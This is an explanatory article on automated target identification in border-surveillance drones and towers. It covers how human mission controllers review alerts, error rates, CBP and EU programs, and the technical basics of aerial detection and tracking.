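# Automated target identification with a human mission controller in border-surveillance drones

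## How a drone alert reaches a human controller

Automated target identification uses software to find things of interest, usually people, vehicles or boats, in images from cameras and other sensors. Border agencies run such software on surveillance towers and are testing and buying it for drones. The software flags an object, and in some systems also labels it with a suspicion. A mission controller, who supervises one or more drones and answers their alerts, then looks at the image and confirms or rejects the flag. Much of the public record comes from the United States, where the Border Patrol watches the land between official crossing points. The Border Patrol is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

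Agencies want the software mainly because they have more to watch than their staff can cover. Federal News Network reported that CBP flew 100,000 drone sorties in 2023 with about 2,000 pilots and more than 330 aircraft, up from 20 operators and half a dozen aircraft roughly five years earlier. Towers and ground sensors add more feeds. On the Canadian border, civilian specialists with several other duties monitor those feeds. In *Northern Border Security*, testimony to Congress from its audit agency, MacLeod (2026) reported that the Border Patrol had filled only 88 of 115 such posts at the end of fiscal year 2024.

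Even if every post were filled, the work would still be tedious. A camera pointed at empty desert may show nothing for hours, yet the person at the screen has to be alert when something moves. CBP officials told contractors in January 2024 that too many crossings go undetected because agents spend long shifts in front of computers, according to The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024). They also shared a 2022 document, according to which new equipment without AI would require more people to monitor it around the clock. These problems explain the interest in computer vision, which The Intercept (2025) describes as pattern matching that finds objects in the desert resembling people or cars.

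The agency hopes to move agents from screens to the field. Hysen, DHS's chief information officer, testified in *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) that more than 200 autonomous towers on the southwest border were already having that effect. But the department's inspector general found in *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (DHS OIG, 2021) that agents often could not respond to alerts because they had other duties. During the 2019 surge in families crossing the border, a supervisor at the station in McAllen, Texas, said that more than 60 percent of its agents were processing and managing detainees full-time. Better detection software would have done little for the station that year, because the sensors were already producing alerts that too few agents were free to answer.

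### One mission, in order

A mission starts when a tower's radar picks up movement, someone walks past a hidden ground sensor, or a drone is scheduled to patrol a stretch of river. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide to police drones, lists three ways of getting the aircraft to the site: a sensor triggers it to launch and navigate by itself, a remote pilot launches it from an operations center or a vehicle, or a pilot on the spot flies it by hand. The idea of having one sensor trigger another is old. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told The Markup that for more than 20 years ground sensors were meant to turn cameras toward intruders, "but the technology never seemed to work". In November 2026, the Border Patrol was researching drones that launch when a sensor triggers them, Rahman (2026) reported in *AI drone "first responders" could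 soon track migrants at US border*.

Once the drone is overhead, its daylight and infrared cameras record, and software searches the images. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) defines the goal of object detection as finding instances of a particular class of object, such as individuals or vehicles, in digital images. A detection is the software's report that an object of a given class is at a given place in an image, usually in the form of a box around the object and a score for how well it fits the class.

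Video consists of many images a second, so the software also has to link the detections of each object from one image to the next. A series of linked detections is called a track. A woman who crosses a field in 40 seconds, filmed at 25 frames a second, can produce a thousand detections, which should all form one track. If the software loses her behind a tree and detects her as a new object when she reappears, it creates a second track for her.

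Most tracks are of no interest to a border agency, so a rule selects which ones go to the controller. The simplest rule is a threshold, a score above which a track becomes an alert. Rules can also filter by type of object. For example, some of the towers that DHS OIG examined distinguish humans from other things and alert agents only to human activity. Other systems add a threat label, which marks a detected person or vehicle as deserving a response. Whether something is a threat is much harder to judge from an image than whether it is a person.

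The alert then has to get someone's attention. HigherGov's *CBP* page, which copies the agency's description of its towers, mentions audible and visual alerts through a web page and a mobile app, so that agents do not have to watch screens.

Search and rescue, a neighboring field, gives the clearest example of what the controller does next. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river rescue in which several drones search for a drowning person. When one drone's software detects a likely victim with a score above the threshold, it raises an alert and the drone starts following them. The controller looks at the imagery and can confirm or reject the sighting. If a branch hides half the object, the controller can also have the drone take more pictures from other heights and angles.

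In the river rescue, after confirming a sighting, the controller notifies an incident commander, who confirms it again and directs the boat crew. On the southwest border, ground sensors and older camera towers sent their alerts to a command center, where agents forwarded them to colleagues on patrol. The newer towers alert field agents directly, and DHS OIG credited them with a quicker response. But direct alerts also remove a person who might have caught a mistake before anyone drove out.

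As a last step, the system can log the alert, the images, the controller's answer and what the agents found. Agrawal and colleagues propose using the controller's answers to retrain the vision model or adjust its settings, which could reduce both false sightings and missed ones. However, software that learns from those answers will also learn from the wrong ones.

### The controller and the jobs next to it

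Agrawal and colleagues call the person who answers alerts the drone commander, while Border Patrol officials tend to write "operator" or just "agent". This work differs from three other jobs, even where one person does several of them.

In CBP's air and marine branch, flying a drone and operating its camera are separate jobs. MacLeod explained that air interdiction agents pilot the drones, while aviation enforcement agents operate the sensors. If the drone launches and navigates by itself, the pilot has less to do, but someone still has to respond to the alerts.

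Video analysts watch the feed itself, so they can notice something the software missed. A controller who looks only at alerts never sees a person who didn't trigger one. Staff who move from watching feeds to answering alerts can therefore no longer catch cases where the software missed someone.

The agent on the ground goes to the location and meets whoever is there. By asking questions or looking at documents, the agent can learn things that no camera shows from 300 feet up, but only after the response is under way.

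One person can do all of these jobs. CBP told DroneLife (2025) that all of the Border Patrol's small-drone pilots are agents or officers first. An agent working alone could launch a drone from a truck, judge the alert on a phone and then walk out to meet the person in the picture. The alert would formally have had human review, although nobody but the agent had looked at it.

### Which action waits for a person

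Agencies keep a person in the process partly because the software makes errors. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021), which draws on emergency drones, describes the stakes as "potentially life or death" when a vision model fails. Another reason is responsibility, since a supervisor or a court can ask an agent why he stopped somebody but cannot usefully question a detector.

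A human reviewer can also change how the government classifies a system. A White House memo of March 2024 required federal agencies to take extra precautions with "rights-impacting" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects somebody's rights. DHS decided that a CBP system for telling people, animals and vehicles apart was outside that category because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objects that the tool's purpose is to start a chain of events that ends in detention, and that people tend to defer to automated output (automation bias). The objection has force, because whether a review protects anyone depends on how often the reviewer would reject a wrong alert.

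A human in the loop must approve a specified action before it happens, while a human on the loop can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* describes the on-the-loop human as having only a supervisory role, and proposes a method for bringing that human back into the loop in tasks that leave time to react. A controller can intervene only if there is enough time, and one with 20 drones and four seconds to respond has very little.

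A drone mission contains several actions, and each can have its own rule, so it is a mistake to apply these phrases to a whole system, as people often do.

Following a person is the earliest action for which a drone requests the controller's confirmation. In the design by Agrawal and colleagues, a drone with low autonomy requests confirmation before it starts tracking. A drone with more autonomy starts tracking at once, informs the other drones and requests confirmation while already overhead. The controller can change the level of autonomy during a mission, for instance by withdrawing permission to track in weather the model wasn't trained on.

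A drone may store footage without a controller's approval. Its camera can record from takeoff, and rejecting an alert ends the pursuit but does not necessarily erase the images. According to The Marshall Project (2026), DHS policy treats the border towers as harmless to rights on the grounds that they only detect, but civil liberties groups such as EFF respond that the towers can take high-resolution images for the government to analyze later. Human review of alerts does not address that concern.

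When officials promise human control, they usually mean control over sending agents. Hysen told Congress that the towers present potential threats to agents "who then determine what actions may be required next". A single system can therefore have a human on the loop for following, no human for storing and a human in the loop for sending agents. People who hear that a border drone "has a human in the loop" learn little unless they know which of these actions the speaker means.

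CBP's descriptions of the human role differ. Under the agency's 2020 account of the towers, as Construction Dive summarized it, agents "have the opportunity" to make the final determination of what an object is and whether it poses a threat, which is weaker than a requirement to do so. In January 2024, officials wrote that if their plans succeeded, "operators would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance". The Markup counted one autonomous component out of 12 in the agency's border command system at the time, with a goal of nine, and concluded that CBP mainly wanted to hand surveillance decisions to AI. An agency could switch its operators from approving each response to monitoring periodically without changing the software.

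### Four outcomes and three rates

Every track has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it was a real target and whether the software raised an alert. The counts below come from an invented example of 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are people crossing the border between official crossing points and the rest are cattle, ranch workers, passing cars and so on.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
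| Real target | 18 (hit) | 2 (miss) | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 (false alarm) | 931 (correctly ignored) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of real targets that produce an alert, is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless tracks that produce an alert, is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Precision, the share of alerts produced by real targets, is 18 out of 67, or about 27 percent.

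With 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, nearly three in four alerts here are wrong, because harmless tracks, such as cattle, outnumber real ones 49 to 1. A buyer given only the recall and false positive rate may well expect most alerts to be right. Precision measures the share of the controller's alerts that are right. Raising the threshold will usually improve precision but also increase misses.

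All three rates also depend on what counts as a real target. An alert for a ranch worker mending a fence is correct if the target is any person, but a false alarm if the target is someone crossing illegally. A vendor can report excellent figures for detecting people while the controller spends the shift on the harder task of judging who is crossing illegally.

An agency can estimate precision from its own log, provided that the controllers' answers are right. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the two misses, which produce no alert. To find them, a tester has to go through the full recordings by eye or send people to walk a known route under the drone and count how many it flags.

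## Systems that border agencies have built, tested or asked for

US agencies began linking sensors to cameras in the 1990s, long before software could pick out a person in an image. The Immigration and Naturalization Service launched the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System, which combined towers, sensors and databases, in 1997, according to EFF. When a sensor went off, someone had to study the video or drive out to learn why. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2005) found that animals, weather and tremors also set off the sensors, so the Border Patrol often sent agents to false alarms. EFF quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the system "yielded few apprehensions as a percentage of detection" and led agents to investigate people who were doing nothing wrong. The system cost nearly $500 million before DHS merged it into another program in 2004, according to Reason's *Homeland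 Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026).

DHS later set out to build a "virtual fence" of connected surveillance equipment through the Secure Border Initiative Network (SBInet). According to a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, CBP had spent about $1 billion by 2010 on 15 tower systems covering 53 miles of Arizona's 387-mile border with Mexico. The Secretary of Homeland Security cancelled the rest in January 2011 over concerns about performance, cost and schedule. Reason quotes the GAO report in another article, but its 2026 article puts the spending at $3 billion without a breakdown, so the GAO's figure is safer to use.

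The same GAO audit examined how the Border Patrol assessed whether its equipment was useful. When agents catch someone or seize drugs, they can record which technology helped them. Between June and December 2016, stations in the Rio Grande Valley sector credited about 500 such assists to Integrated Fixed Towers, a type of surveillance tower that the sector did not have. GAO attributed the error partly to the Border Patrol's limited guidance on checking data. Newer systems could have the same problem, because an agency that wants to calculate the precision of its alerts has to rely on similar entries by busy agents.

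### The autonomous towers

In early 2018, CBP tested four towers of a new kind near San Diego, the Autonomous Surveillance Towers made by the defense contractor Anduril. By the summer of 2020 it had bought 56 more and planned to deploy up to 200, according to Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020). The towers run on solar power, so they can stand where the electricity grid doesn't reach. In July 2020 they became a program of record, a status that lets CBP keep buying them from allotted funds, according to Martin's *CBP-Used Autonomous Surveillance Tech Gets Program of Record Status* (2020).

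When the tower's radar detects movement, software turns the camera to the object, follows it and classifies it. If the software identifies an item of interest, such as a person or a vehicle, it alerts agents, who judge the alert and decide how to respond.

The most recent official result is in GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), which reports that CBP's existing towers met all three of their performance requirements. The requirements date from November 2021 and cover detection, availability and data transmission. None of them covers what the agent does with an alert. The existing towers include four systems, among them older camera towers whose video staff watch themselves, and GAO gives no detection rate for any of the four. Passing the detection requirement also doesn't show how often an Anduril tower mistakes a cow for a person.

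Testing for future deployments had not begun, although CBP plans to add many more towers. GAO counts 803 towers in the field (830 elsewhere in the same assessment) and expects 2,300 by March 2034. Two years before that assessment, The Markup reported a target of 1,000 for 2034. Almost all of the 1,497 additional towers are to be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and the sea. Detecting small boats among waves is a different problem from detecting people in a desert, so results from the land border may not carry over.

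CBP officials expect about $1 billion for the program from the budget law of July 2025. According to Reason, the law requires every new tower to have "autonomous capabilities", and The Intercept had reported that only Anduril could meet that requirement right away. Other companies now seem able to meet it too. In the spring of 2026, CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow within a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. Agents and outside validators take part in the testing. But FedScoop reports no scores or pass mark from the hearing, so "autonomy" could mean anything from turning a camera without help to telling a rancher from a smuggler.

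Recognition software also depends on working cameras. More than 30 percent of the Border Patrol's camera towers were out of order in 2024, according to internal memos that Government Technology describes. In early 2023, CBP officials had expected operational shortfalls of up to 36 percent by 2025, according to TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures*. Officials told GAO that the situation has since improved because of more spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment on older towers.

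The evidence on whether working towers help to catch anyone is poor. Government Technology mentions a DHS-funded study that found "strong evidence" that the Integrated Fixed Towers had a negative effect on apprehension levels. The towers may have failed, or people may have avoided them, since one official said that border crossers would often walk around them. Because these towers are one of the older systems, the study can't settle much about newer recognition software. Dave Maass of EFF told Reason that studies have never been able to show that surveillance towers are effective, whether for deterring people or for knowing what is going on. He has a point about the record, but a lack of good studies is weaker evidence against the towers than a good study showing that they don't work.

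Migrants' safety matters as well as arrests. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh of the Migration Policy Institute, a research organization, told The Markup that remote towers and phones have helped the Border Patrol rescue migrants who were hurt, ill or dehydrated. Samuel Chambers, a border researcher, told the same outlet that surveillance makes people take longer routes, which require more energy and water and raise the risk of death. Both effects could be real, but the three requirements for the towers cover neither.

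### Drones that launch from a dock

The Border Patrol has told companies that it wants more drones, which can follow people who walk around a surveillance tower. At a 2025 "industry day", where officials present their needs to contractors, its slides included several requests for small drones with AI for the "detection, tracking, and classification" of targets, according to The Intercept's *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*. Late that year, U.S. Customs and Border Protection issued a request for information to drone makers, *Level III Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), with responses due by December 12.

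Other slides go beyond finding people and vehicles. For a region that stretches from Kentucky to Florida, officials asked for advanced AI to identify and track "suspicious activity" in cities, but did not define the term. On the slide for another region, which includes inland Nevada and Oklahoma, they wrote that cities make it hard to tell normal activity from suspicious activity, a difficulty that might also keep the software from working. CBP did not answer The Intercept's questions about the slides.

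Some of this has already gone beyond requests. DHS's 2024 inventory of its AI systems lists RAPTOR, which uses radar, infrared and video data to "detect and track suspicious activities" along the border. The entry, which The Intercept quotes, gives no error rate. It also doesn't specify whether the software classifies activities as suspicious or whether "suspicious activities" is just the agency's name for people and vehicles near the border.

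The most detailed request for drones came on November 6, 2026, when the Border Patrol asked companies about drones that wait in docking stations and take off when a tower, a sensor or another system raises an alert. Rahman reports that they should be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three. Someone walking at five kilometers an hour covers about 400 meters in five minutes and 250 in three, and the drone still has to fly to the spot, so it may have to search for the person who set off the sensor.

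Once there, the drone should detect, identify and track "items of interest", several at a time and by day or night. It should locate them, point its camera at them and alert agents, who could receive live video, pictures and locations in the field. Afterwards it would fly back, land and recharge by itself. Because the launch is automatic, agents would not decide whether to send the drone. The alert comes after the software has found its targets and aimed the camera, so an agent would first see a person when the drone was already filming. The agent could still decide whether anyone should go there.

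CBP gave people and vehicles as examples of items of interest for the towers. In Rahman's account of the drone request, they include people suspected of crossing illegally, vehicles in remote or unauthorized areas, and suspected contraband. A camera can record a person on foot at a certain place and time, but the suspicion has to come from a rule in the software (for example, that anyone walking there at night is suspect) or from the agent. A company responding to the request would have to choose between the two, and the choice determines how much is left for the agent to judge.

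The 2005 audit contains a good argument for such drones. If a sensor can't tell a cow from a person, sending a drone to look is cheaper than sending an agent in a truck. A false alarm would then require only one short flight. The drone would also spare people who live or work near the border a visit from the Border Patrol, although they would have a drone overhead instead. Whether the agency would save much time depends on how many flights end with an alert that an agent has to check, which it could learn only from a trial.

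CBP had not decided to buy or deploy any of this. According to the records Rahman describes, it was still finding out what was available, might use the companies' answers to plan a purchase and might first invite some of them to demonstrate their drones. The request shows what the Border Patrol would like the software to do, but the accuracy of the software and of the agents who would answer its alerts remains untested.

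### European research projects

The European Union has funded more ambitious projects. ROBORDER ran from May 2017 to August 2021 and cost €8.9 million, of which the EU contributed €8 million. Its partners, who included research institutes, companies, police forces and ministries, wanted to build a complete border surveillance system from drones, boats, underwater vehicles and ground robots that could work alone or in swarms. The fullest public account is *ROBORDER* by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making and obtained many of the project's documents through access-to-information requests.

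The robots were to carry optical and thermal cameras and devices that pick up radio signals, such as those from mobile phones. An operator would state a goal, and the software would select suitable robots, sensors and communication links and turn the goal into commands. The software would also help identify criminal activities early, which is much more ambitious than finding people. One project document describes a fully autonomous system in which people "contribute only for inspection and supervision purposes". The passage AlgorithmWatch quotes does not name any action that requires approval.

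The partners had planned tests from the Greek islands to the Irish border, but they tested the land and sea scenarios in Portugal, Bulgaria, Italy and Greece. In one scenario, ten people crossed a border on foot and split into two groups of five. In others, a van or truck crossed, a drone flew over the border, a small boat approached the shore or entered a port, and someone jammed or faked the signals that the robots use to communicate and navigate.

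Staged crossings like these are well suited to measuring recall, and the project had performance indicators and a method for evaluating them. The EU's Research Executive Agency at first refused AlgorithmWatch's request for the method, citing public security, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move*. The agency also blacked out the details of the demonstrations in the documents it released. The public list of deliverables on CORDIS's *autonomous swarm of heterogeneous RObots for BORDER surveillance*, a page in the EU's database of research projects, includes a market analysis and several reports on publicity, but no evaluation of the demonstrations. Project members published a paper on an object detector, among many others on radar and radio technology, but even very good detector results would not show how well the whole swarm and its operators performed in the field.

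Public accounts of ROBORDER's results contradict each other. In *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's own summary of its last 16 months on CORDIS, the partners wrote that the field demonstrations succeeded and validated both prototypes. But in November 2025 AlgorithmWatch reported the contents of a newly disclosed document, the project's *General Consolidated Report*. According to that report, ROBORDER achieved most of its objectives, but its demonstrations "fall short of achieving their intended outcome", which was to validate the platform and its modules. The less flattering account is more credible, because the partners had a strong incentive to report success in a public summary, whereas the consolidated report became public only because someone requested it.

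The disclosed documents give some reasons for the poor results. The pandemic delayed all the pilots, the Portuguese drone maker Tekever failed as coordinator, and the partners' use of resources differed greatly from the plan. The poor results may therefore not reflect the quality of the recognition software, but four years of work and €8 million of EU money produced no public evidence that it was good.

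The EU fully funded BorderUAS with about €7 million from June 2020 to May 2024. The project had the simpler goal of putting advanced sensors on a lighter-than-air drone, which could stay up for a long time at low cost. The sensors included radar, lasers, infrared and acoustic cameras, and cameras that can reveal a person's path from disturbed vegetation. Software on the ground would analyze the recordings and look for patterns in the routes people take, and border police would follow events on a web-based command system.

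The partners never managed to integrate the complete system into a drone. This had been one of the project's major objectives, and the failure forced them to change and limit the trials, according to the final review quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *BORDERUAS*. They focused instead on the sensors and data analysis and held three field trials, in Croatia, on the Romanian border and on the border between Greece and Bulgaria. The trial results are not public, and the public record does not show the system reaching the stage where a controller would have had something to confirm. The reviewers found the system's cost-efficiency unclear and the plans for using it "not convincing".

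ROBORDER's results went into a Greek project called REACTION. The Greek migration ministry coordinates it, and an EU fund for border management and visas pays for it, rather than a research program. REACTION is meant to provide another complete surveillance platform with swarms of unmanned vehicles. The authorities want to connect it to existing systems at the reception centers for migrants and at the police station in Evros, the region on the land border with Turkey. In the long run, they expect to extend the technology to all drones of the Greek security and armed forces. AlgorithmWatch and a German television program asked CERTH, the Greek research center that coordinated ROBORDER and now works on REACTION, which parts of the older project it is using, but CERTH did not say.

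REACTION's platform is also supposed to "continuously improve". The phrase could mean regular software updates, or it could mean that the software learns from its recordings or its operators' answers. The difference is important because the platform's predecessor never passed its own validation.

In a document on the project's business model, ROBORDER's partners described the system as a tool for Frontex, the EU's border agency, and planned to connect it to software that Frontex already uses. They admitted in the same document that the project would produce a prototype, not a product ready for sale. It is hard to find out from the EU whether any of the work reached a border agency. The EU's Research Executive Agency told AlgorithmWatch that it has no reports on how project results were applied and does not monitor or evaluate their uptake.

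### NATO's eastern flank

NATO is planning a network of sensors and drones, called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, along 3,500 kilometers of its borders with Russia and Belarus. According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* (August 2026), AI would help detect and track threats and would control fleets of drones that do dull work such as hovering over an area and waiting for an incursion. A shared data system would connect the drones to satellites and member states' information systems.

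A human operator would have the final say on whether a drone strikes a target, but would not have to fly the drone, because "we don't have a million pilots", as Ben Schiff, the US Army major who manages the data system, put it. This is a military plan, so a mistaken confirmation could kill someone instead of sending a patrol to the wrong place. But CBP applies the same reasoning to its towers and drones. There are too many machines for people to steer, so people make only the final decision. If there are too few people to fly the drones, there may also be too few to look carefully at everything the drones report. TechRadar's article does not give the number of decisions one operator would have to make in an hour.

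### No published error rate for controllers

None of these audits, project reviews and procurement records shows how often controllers confirm false alerts or reject correct ones. The 2005 finding that few detections led to an apprehension comes closest, but it combines false alarms from the sensors, people who had left before agents arrived and any mistakes by whoever watched the video.

This gap is strange, because officials and companies keep citing the human decision as the safeguard. CBP could fill it using its existing autonomy tests, in which agents already take part. Testers could send a known mix of people, cattle and vehicles past the cameras, show the agents the resulting alerts and count how many false alerts they confirm.

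## How software finds and follows people and vehicles from the air

GAO's assessment gives no detection rate for CBP's towers, but researchers have tested the same kind of software on public sets of aerial images. Their results are a rough guide to what a controller can expect, although the detectors that border agencies buy may perform better or worse.

### How many pixels a person covers

The daylight camera on a drone records colors and fine detail but is of little use in the dark. The thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it also works at night. Its images have lower resolution and less texture than daylight images, as *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) notes.

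The size of a person in the image depends on the altitude, the lens and the sensor. For a camera that points straight down:

pixels = (S × f × N) / (H × w)

Here S is the size of the object, f the focal length of the lens, N the number of pixels across the image, H the altitude and w the width of the sensor. For example, a 4K camera might have an 8-millimeter lens and 3,840 pixels across a sensor 9.6 millimeters wide. From above, a standing person is mostly head and shoulders, about 50 by 30 centimeters. At 100 meters, the 50 centimeters cover 0.5 × 8 × 3,840 / (100 × 9.6) = 16 pixels and the 30 centimeters about 10, so the person covers about 160 of the image's 8.3 million pixels. Doubling the altitude halves both dimensions to 8 by 5 pixels, a quarter of the area.

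| Altitude | 4K daylight image | Same image shrunk to 640 pixels wide | Thermal image, 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 32 × 19 | 5.3 × 3.2 | 10 × 6 |
| 100 m | 16 × 10 | 2.7 × 1.6 | 5 × 3 |
| 200 m | 8 × 5 | 1.3 × 0.8 | 2.5 × 1.5 |

The thermal column assumes a 12-millimeter lens and a sensor 7.7 millimeters wide. Tilting the camera brings more of the body into view. At 45 degrees and the same 100 meters of altitude, the person is 141 meters away but appears about 27 pixels tall and 11 wide in the 4K image.

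Many detectors shrink their input to 640 pixels to save time, which can make them miss people. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed a walker in 4K from 117 meters and ran YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on the video. With the image shrunk to 640 pixels, the walker was among the 16 highest-scoring detections in only 1.8 percent of the sampled frames. This rose to 89 percent at 1,280 pixels, and to 92 percent when they cut each frame into 24 full-resolution tiles, which takes 24 times as much computing as the 640-pixel image. The walker was an easy target because they wore red on bright gravel.

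### From pixels to boxes

A detector is a neural network, a program that learns its many numerical settings from images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. For many places in the image, the network outputs a box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a score. Boxes with a score of 0.8 are not necessarily right 80 percent of the time.

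The network can lose small objects because it condenses the image in stages. *LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a detector in which one cell of the main internal map represents 16 by 16 pixels, so the person at 100 meters would barely fill one cell. Later stages can hardly recover detail already lost. Cutting the image into tiles and enlarging them keeps the detail, but the detector can draw two boxes around the same person where tiles overlap.

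Many detectors produce several boxes around one object even when the image isn't tiled. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. Detectors in the newer DETR family are trained to output one box per object and can skip this step.

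### What average precision measures

Overlap also determines whether a test counts a box as correct, usually at an IoU of at least 0.5. This threshold is harder to meet for small objects. If the software places a 16-by-10 box 4 pixels too far along its long side, the IoU is 120/200 = 0.6 and the box counts as correct. The same 4-pixel error on an 8-by-5 box gives an IoU of 20/60 = 0.33, so the test records a miss and a false detection.

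Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance at all thresholds. The tester sorts a class's detections by score and goes down the list, calculating precision and recall (counted here in boxes instead of tracks) after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It reaches 100 if the detector finds every real object and scores all of them above every false detection. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while plain AP usually averages the results for ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The score for several classes is the average of their APs, often written mAP.

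A controller cannot tell from a detector's AP how many false alerts to expect in an hour. AP depends only on the order of the detector's scores, whereas the number of alerts depends on where the agency sets the threshold and how much empty land the camera films. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares four detectors on forest images. All four had an AP between 54 and 58 for people, calculated on a set that included 4,400 images without people. On those 4,400 images, at a threshold of 0.25, one detector drew about 21 false "person" boxes per image. Two others drew at least one false box in 27 and 43 percent of the images, respectively, and the fourth drew none.

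A count of false detections per image is more useful once it is converted into the number of alerts a controller would receive. On photographs from mountain search exercises, Venkat and Anjali's best system averaged 0.64 false detections per image. They calculate that a drone processing two images a second would produce about 77 a minute, or 4,600 an hour. But a single rock can cause hundreds of these detections, so the controller would get far fewer separate alerts if the software recognized it as the same object each time. Venkat and Anjali have not yet measured how many would remain.

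### From boxes to tracks

To link boxes into tracks, the software uses each object's recent movement to predict where it will be in the next image. It compares the predicted boxes with the new detections by overlap, and often by appearance, and pairs the best matches. It starts a new track for any unmatched detection, and keeps an unmatched track for a number of frames before dropping it, in case the object is only behind a tree.

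Sharp turns by the drone disrupt these predictions because everything in the image jumps at once. For *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues filmed 42 videos with such maneuvers from 80 to 120 meters and tested 11 trackers with the same detector. In the seven test videos, the best tracker made 256 identity switches, where an object's track number changes, and the worst made 6,452.

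MOTA, the most common overall score for trackers, hardly reflects this difference because it combines identity switches with missed objects and false detections, which are far more numerous. The tracker with the highest MOTA in the test (68.2 percent) made 1,394 switches, while the one with only 256 scored 67.0 percent, so an agency that chose by MOTA would get over five times as many switches.

Some identity switches split one person's track in two, which produces an extra alert. A worse kind occurs when two people pass close together and their tracks swap. If the controller has confirmed one of them, the confirmation then follows the wrong person. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports that combining motion, overlap and appearance, and protecting the stored appearance of each object, led to 58.7 percent fewer identity switches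 than an older tracker, DeepSORT, on drone video of vehicles.

### Radar, ground sensors and the map

A camera measures direction well but distance badly, while radar measures distance well. To combine their reports, the software converts them to the same map coordinates and time, then checks whether the positions are close enough, given their likely errors, to come from the same object. If they are, it averages them, giving more weight to the more accurate one. With independent errors of 10 meters for the radar and 20 for the camera, the weights are 1/10² and 1/20², so the radar counts four times as much. The combined error is 1/√(1/100 + 1/400), or about 9 meters. A simple ground sensor gives only a time and a rough location, so it can at most add evidence for a track that passed nearby.

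Agreement between the sensors shows that something is there, but often not what it is. A cow can trigger a ground sensor, return a radar echo and show up warm in the thermal image. A controller who counted these as three independent signs of a person would badly overestimate the evidence.

To put a camera track on the map, the software needs the drone's position, the camera's direction and the height of the ground. It extends a line from the camera through the object's pixel until the line meets the ground. On flat land, the object is H × tan θ from the point below the drone, where H is the drone's height above the ground and θ is the angle between the line and the vertical. At a height of 100 meters, an error of one degree shifts the position by less than 2 meters if the camera points straight down, by 7 meters at 60 degrees and by 64 meters at 80 degrees. Near a border, a 64-meter error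 can place someone in the wrong country. An error of 10 meters in the terrain height shifts the position at 60 degrees by 17 meters.

### Results on aerial benchmarks

Most researchers compare their detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities with ten classes of people and vehicles. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68 percent of the objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. The detector in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (Islam, 2026) reached an average precision (AP) of 48.4 and an AP50 of 74.3 on the validation images, compared with a previous best AP of 42.3. Its AP for small objects was 39.6. Its overall AP fell to 37.6 on separate test images, so any single figure may mislead.

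Islam's detector is a large transformer that works on images 2,048 pixels wide and takes 180 milliseconds per image on an H100, a data-center chip. Islam tried to reduce the computation by using coarser patches for empty parts of the image. With 70 percent of the patches, the AP was still 47.9, but the time per image fell only to about 153 milliseconds. Detectors small enough for quick use do much worse. Two recent YOLO models score 28 to 29 at 640 pixels, according to *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026). Instead of using a small detector, an agency can send the video to a powerful computer on the ground if the radio link can carry it.

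The usual dataset for thermal images is HIT-UAV, which *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes as 2,898 infrared images taken by day and night from 60 to 130 meters. Venkat and Anjali inferred from the image numbers that the images come from 39 recordings, each with images in both the official training set and the official test set. A detector can therefore score well by learning the scenes. When they kept whole recordings apart, the share of people that their own small detector found fell from 32.7 to 12.3 percent. Under a similar separation, YOLO11n, a standard detector, found 54.5 percent, with 0.14 false detections per image. This result is more relevant to a border agency than higher scores on the official split because it measures detection in scenes the detector had not trained on.

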